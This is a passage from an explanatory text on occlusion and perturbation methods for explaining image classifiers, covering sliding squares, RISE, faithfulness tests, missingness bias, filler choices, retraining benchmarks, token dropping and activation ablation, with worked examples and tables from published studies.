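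Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Dividing an image into a 7 by 7 grid gives 49 regions and 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, possible sets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which regions can be hidden. Hiding each region alone and each pair needs only 1 + 49 + 1,176 = 1,226 runs, including one on the original image. This would reveal the two dogs and the two wheels, but it would miss three dogs if any one of them was enough for the classifier.

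*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* instead removes parts of a correctly classified image one at a time, always choosing the part whose removal lowers the correct class's score least, and stops when the network gets the label wrong. In the examples above, this procedure would keep one of the two dogs but both wheels. Simplified bedroom images kept the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The procedure finds one set of parts that is enough for a correct classification, but other sets may be enough too.

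### Square size and stride

The size of the square determines which regions can seem important. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed this in *SAM* with pictures of a tennis ball on a black background, using squares of five sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels wide.

When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps for squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank. Even the 29-pixel square could hide only about 15% of the ball, and the classifier could still recognise the ball from the rest. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. A 53-pixel square overlaps a 19-pixel ball at 53 + 19 − 1 = 71 positions along each axis, so the highlighted area can be up to 71 pixels wide.

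A researcher who doesn't know the size of the relevant object can't choose the right size of square in advance, but comparing maps made with several sizes helps. If covering an area changes the classifier's output only when the square is large, the classifier may be using one large feature or several nearby clues that can replace one another.

Bansal and colleagues also tested 1,735 photographs with four classifiers. Changing the size of a 53-pixel square by one pixel hardly altered the maps, but the scores for how well the maps located the main object varied by about 10% of their average. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of square size.

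The stride mainly affects how finely the map is sampled and how much computation it takes. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, but the square stays the same size, so the map becomes smoother without showing finer structure. If the stride is larger than the square, some pixels are never hidden.

### Averaging over random masks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaced the sliding square with random masks that each hide about half the image. This method produced the heatmaps in the pointing task. Each mask is made by filling a 7 by 7 grid at random with zeros and ones, enlarging the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping the result at a random position. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the hidden areas.

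With N masks, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) = [1 / (N × m̄)] Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

where Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image and m̄ is the average mask value, here 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the soft edges, this is simply the average prediction when the pixel is visible.

Because random masks often hide both dogs at once, they can reveal regions that duplicate each other. If each region is visible half the time, the average score is 1 when dog A is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant region is visible. For the bicycle, the averages are 0.5 for a wheel and 0.25 for an irrelevant region. In both cases, the average for the relevant region is 0.25 higher. Researchers usually rescale a map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The maps for the two cases then look identical, as they do with Shapley values.

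In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also gave some probability to "cow", and the RISE map showed that this came from the one black sheep. The method needs many runs per image, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes. RISE still requires a choice of scale, because the cells of its grid are 32 pixels wide.

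### How faithful the maps are

A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones the network depends on. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness. In the deletion test, they remove the pixels the map ranks as most important first and plot the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, they start with a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

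| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG16, sliding square | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did better on both tests, but the comparison is uneven. The sliding square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs, while RISE used 8,000 for ResNet-50. The researchers also tried only one size of square.

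Later evaluations generally support the faithfulness of methods that hide parts of the input. Like Selvaraju, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as faithful but slow. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compares methods on satellite and aerial images. Occlusion scored highest on one faithfulness measure for two of three datasets, but on another measure, a different method came first for each dataset. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests maps that remain provably stable under small changes to the image. Deleting the top pixels caused the steepest initial drop in confidence for RISE and one other method.

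These tests hide pixels and measure the output, which gives methods that do the same an advantage over methods based on gradients.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. One test checked whether the highest point of each map was inside a box around the main object. Another measured how much the map changed when the image changed slightly. The table shows four of the networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the others use various forms of attention.

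| Network | Inside the box, occlusion | Inside the box, RISE | Change in map, occlusion | Change in map, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 82% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 73% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| MaxViT-S | 66% | 70% | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 96% | 92% | 0.71 | 0.27 |

RISE maps were much more stable on all eight networks, probably because they average over many masks. A random point was inside the box 61% of the time, which makes the location scores less impressive, and occlusion on MaxViT-S did hardly better than that. A low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because if the classifier really uses the background, a faithful map should highlight it.

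Nishankar and colleagues found that a method's ranking on one network poorly predicted its ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35. Their faithfulness measure barely distinguished the methods, but they used only 20 random tests per image to save time, and more tests might have separated the methods better.

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods whose rankings had a median correlation below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. For occlusion, these include the size of the square, the stride, the choice between score and probability, and the filler, which can itself change the prediction.

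Even a perfect result on the deletion and insertion tests concerns only the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a network may reach the same output for an altered image through different internal computations. Suppose a classifier normally recognises a Pomeranian by its face, but can use the fur when the face is hidden. Covering the face with the grey square would not change the label, so the map would give the face little importance, even though the network used it in the original photograph. Detecting this switch requires recording the network's activations for both images.

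## A brain scan misread when irrelevant regions are hidden

The filler used to hide part of an image can change a prediction by itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from a vision transformer trained to find tumours in brain MRI scans. The model correctly labelled one scan "tumour", and the label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out parts of the scan but left some of the relevant regions visible. When they blacked out only irrelevant regions, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

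Taken at face value, this would mean that the classifier had recognised the tumour from parts of the scan that don't contain it. It is more likely that the black patches themselves pushed the prediction towards "healthy". Occlusion can't separate these explanations, because it measures only the total change. Let v be the visible part of an image x, let x̃ be the image with filler in the hidden part, and let g(v) be the prediction the classifier would make from v alone. Then

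f(x) − f(x̃) = [f(x) − g(v)] + [g(v) − f(x̃)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing information, and the second is the effect of the filler. Suppose the probability of "tumour" is 0.95 for the whole scan, 0.90 from the visible part alone and 0.30 with black patches. The total drop is 0.65, of which only 0.05 comes from lost information.

In practice, g(v) is unknown, because most classifiers need a value for every pixel. We can define it as the average prediction over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region, but computing this average requires a good model of what images look like.

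The filler may also have affected the results in an example from Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). A classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, but greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The background may have contained real clues, such as rails, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop the grey caused. When the researchers filled hidden areas with realistic generated content instead, the drops were often smaller.

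### Measuring missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name missingness bias to systematic shifts in predictions caused by the filler. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues count how often a classifier predicts each class on whole inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen parts hidden. If p_c is the share of whole inputs that it assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs, the bias is

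B = Σ q_c log(q_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which t-SNE also uses. It is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 whole scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it labels 25 "tumour" and 75 "healthy". With natural logarithms,

B = 0.25 log(0.25/0.50) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.50) ≈ −0.17 + 0.30 = 0.13

The measure has two weaknesses. First, if masking changes 20 labels from "tumour" to "healthy" and 20 others from "healthy" to "tumour", B is 0 although 40 predictions have changed. Second, if the masks cover the whole tumour in 25 scans, "healthy" is a reasonable label for what is left, and B would be 0.13 even if the model did not react to the filler. Sridhar and colleagues partly address the second weakness by avoiding the central patches, which are the most likely to contain a tumour, and the shift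 towards "healthy" persisted.

B also ignores the classifier's confidence, because it counts only the most probable class. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, report that classifiers give unreliable probabilities for inputs that explanation methods have changed. An occlusion map of a probability can therefore be misleading even if the predicted label never changes.

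### Retraining on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) studied the problem before it had this name. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. They tested the classifier ResNet-50 on the altered photographs, then trained new copies of it from scratch on photographs altered in the same way.

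| Photographs | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained on originals | 76.7% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | Trained on originals | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | Trained on altered photographs | 63.5% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information for 63.5% accuracy, so accuracy fell to 0.5% mostly because the altered photographs looked unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues tested methods that rank pixels by importance. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained five new networks and measured their accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall more. Replacing the pixels ranked highest by three standard gradient-based methods reduced accuracy less than replacing random pixels.

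They checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were useful, using a ranking that listed the useless inputs as most important. Removing the useless inputs without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

Retraining shows whether a new network can do without certain pixels, not whether the original network relied on them. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their snouts. If researchers hide every snout and retrain, the new network may learn to use ears and reach the same accuracy. The test would then suggest that snouts are unimportant, although the original classifier depended on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network and that duplicated information can delay the drop in accuracy.

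The shape of the hidden area can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good explanation method picks out the object's pixels to be hidden. A retrained network can still classify the image by which side is blank. Its accuracy stays high, so the method scores badly even though it found the right pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this effect can be large. They trained a network to classify small photographs into ten categories from the masks alone, without any of the images' colours. With masks from one explanation method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

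To make the masks harder to detect, they filled each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours had a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If several neighbouring pixels were hidden, they solved for all their values together.

The researchers then ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a constant filler, the two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.01), but with the new filler the correlation was 0.61. When they removed the most important pixels first, the new filler also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. A better filler can therefore make retraining unnecessary for ranking explanation methods, and skipping it saved about 99% of the computing time.

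### Crossword puzzles and dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues tested what classifiers predict when parts of a photograph are missing by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they hid more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least important patches first.

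The pattern of hidden patches is part of the cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that hiding random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions. Important regions tend to be next to each other, so an image with them blacked out looks less like a maze or a crossword than one with random patches blacked out.

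To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides many random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions. They ran LIME eight times, each time filling the hidden regions with a different colour. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for one colour overlapped with those for another only slightly more than random lists would.

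They also hid the top regions to see how often the label changed. For ResNet-50, it changed about equally often whether the regions came from its own explanation, another network's or a random list. The deletion test that compared RISE with the sliding square also hides the top regions, so it could have the same weakness.

Vision transformers turn each patch into a token, and attention can work with any number of tokens, so researchers can delete the tokens of the hidden patches instead of painting over the patches. The remaining tokens keep their position information. When Jain and colleagues did this with the transformer ViT-S, it kept its original label far longer than ResNet-50 did. If the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one.

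Some of this advantage comes from the transformer itself. ViT-S had much less bias than ResNet-50 even when both were given black patches, although dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

A convolutional network can't skip patches, because its filters need a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi approximate this by applying the mask in every layer and filling the edge of the hidden area with averages of neighbouring values. With half of each image hidden in random patches, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70%.

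### What each remedy measures

The remedies differ in the question they answer, so the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or average colour | What does the network predict if this area is a flat colour? | The colour and the shape of the mask can affect the prediction |
| Blur | How much does the prediction depend on fine detail here? | Colours and rough shapes remain |
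| Generated content | What if something else plausible were here? | The generator may restore the hidden object |
| Dropping tokens | What does the transformer predict from the other patches? | It may not have trained on incomplete images |
| Retraining | How well can a new network do without this area? | The new network may use different clues |
| Correcting the outputs | What does a corrected classifier predict? | The correction can't restore lost information |

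Agarwal and Nguyen compared four of the fillers on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced the whole bird, then checked how often a classifier still gave the correct label.

| Filler in place of the bird | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Many blurred and grey birds were still recognisable, partly because their outlines remained visible. But the filler with the lowest score isn't necessarily the best. Noise may score lowest because it disrupts the classifier, and some correct answers are legitimate because the surroundings can be a clue to the species.

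A blurred image can still contain a lot of information. When the researchers blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the classifier still assigned the correct class an average probability of 0.32. If blurring a region has no effect, the classifier may still be using the region's colour or rough shape.

Generated content looks more natural, but it can restore what the researcher wanted to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may replace with another snout. The prediction would then hardly change even if the classifier relied on the snout. This result is sensible for measuring what the snout adds to the information in the rest of the picture, but not for finding which pixels the classifier uses.

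The result also depends on how well the generator fills in the hidden region. Agarwal and Nguyen's generator could replace a bird with a realistic background, but when they hid the background instead, it filled the space with feathers and beaks.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the filler and the network unchanged and correct the class scores. If z is the list of scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

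R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the whole image as closely as possible. With m classes, there are m² + m numbers to learn, or only 20 for four classes. The training problem is convex, meaning that it has no local minima that are worse than the best solution.

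In their illustration, a masked scan has a probability of 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumour", and the correction changes this to 40% and 60%. Adding about 1.25 to the score for "tumour" would be enough, because

log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25

The next table gives the missingness bias of vision transformers on three collections of medical images, as reported in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Each figure for the output correction is an average over different shares of hidden patches, from none to 15/16 of the image. Attention masking stops the visible patches from receiving information from the hidden ones.

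| Remedy | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Average colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Output correction | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Changing the filler from black to the average colour increased the bias in two of the three collections. Retraining worked best for the brain scans, and output correction worked best for the other two collections.

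However, the comparison gives the output correction an advantage, because the researchers fitted a separate correction for each share of hidden patches, while the retrained network used the same weights for every share. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

A correction can also lower the bias without restoring the right predictions. For example, raising the score for "tumour" until half the masked scans had that label could bring B down to 0 while labelling the wrong scans. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, which their correction generally improved on masked inputs. But if a healthy scan and a scan with a tumour get the same scores when masked, their corrected scores will also be the same.

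The correction also complicates explanations, because the map now explains the corrected classifier rather than the original one. The correction learns to reproduce the original label even when the mask covers the tumour. If it can infer that label from other parts of the scan, hiding the tumour will have less effect, and the map will understate how much the original classifier relied on the tumour.

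### Dropping tokens from medical images

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use token dropping to test whether a classifier relies on the object or its surroundings. They delete each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and record the change in the probability of the correct class. They argue that this avoids missingness bias because it uses no filler and the shortened input is still a natural one for a transformer.

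Their own evidence for this is a set of eight masked photographs. ResNet-50 got all of them wrong, mistaking a panda for a football and a corgi for a doormat, while transformers with the hidden tokens deleted got them right. This comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding patches, so we can't tell which made the difference. Jain and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested black patches and dropped tokens in the same transformer.

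The brain scan shows that a transformer's architecture alone doesn't prevent the problem when the filler is black. The attention masking results more directly challenge the claim about token dropping. If the visible patches can't receive information from the hidden ones in any layer, their vectors should be the same as if the hidden tokens had been deleted. Yet attention masking reduced the bias only slightly for the X-rays and breast tissue, and increased it for the brain scans.

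Lost information may explain part of this. "Healthy" is a reasonable label for a brain scan with no visible tumour, whereas ImageNet has no class for a photograph with nothing in it. But an image with missing tokens can also be unlike the training data. If a transformer was always trained on 196 tokens, nothing in its training ensures sensible predictions from 20. Deleting one token at a time, as Kang and colleagues do, is a much smaller change and probably a safer one.

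Even then, the result for an image can depend on the method. Kang and colleagues compared their results for 4,375 photographs with those from a test that added noise to the object or to its surroundings. Across three transformers and two ways of scoring, the methods disagreed about whether the surroundings mattered more than the object on 20–40% of images. The two tests also defined the object differently and changed areas of different sizes, so the filler is not the only possible reason for the disagreement.

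### Replacing activations inside a network

Ablation raises the same problem, because an ablated unit must still have some value when the later layers run. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that setting the hidden part of a convolutional layer to zero created an artificial edge, which strongly activated edge-detecting filters.

Besides zero, common replacements for a unit's activation are its average and its value on a randomly chosen input, the latter being called resampling. Suppose a unit's activation a is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, including the input under study. The next layer computes max(0, a − 8), so its output before any replacement is 2.

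| Replacement for the activation of 10 | Output of the next layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Average (5) | 0 | 2 |
| Resampled (0 or 10) | 0 or 2 | 1 on average |

Zero is a normal value for this unit, but it would be unusual for a unit whose activation is always between 8 and 10. This unit's average, 5, never occurs on real inputs. Resampling always gives a value the unit really takes, but that value may not fit the other activations, such as when a unit for cat ears is active in a photograph of a car. Setting the unit to zero measures the effect of switching it off, while resampling measures the effect of losing the information it carries about this particular input.

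Even with a suitable replacement, a small effect doesn't prove that the unit contributed nothing, because later layers can compensate. Suppose the unit has activation a, a later unit has activation b = max(0, 10 − a), and the output is a + b. If a is 8, then b is 2 and the output is 10. Setting a to 0 raises b to 10, so the output is still 10, even though a contributed 8 of the original 10.

Researchers can detect this by ablating a while holding b at its original value of 2. The output then falls to 2, which shows that a contributed 8. In a real network, they may not know which later units compensate, so they need to record changes in the later layers' activations as well as in the final output.
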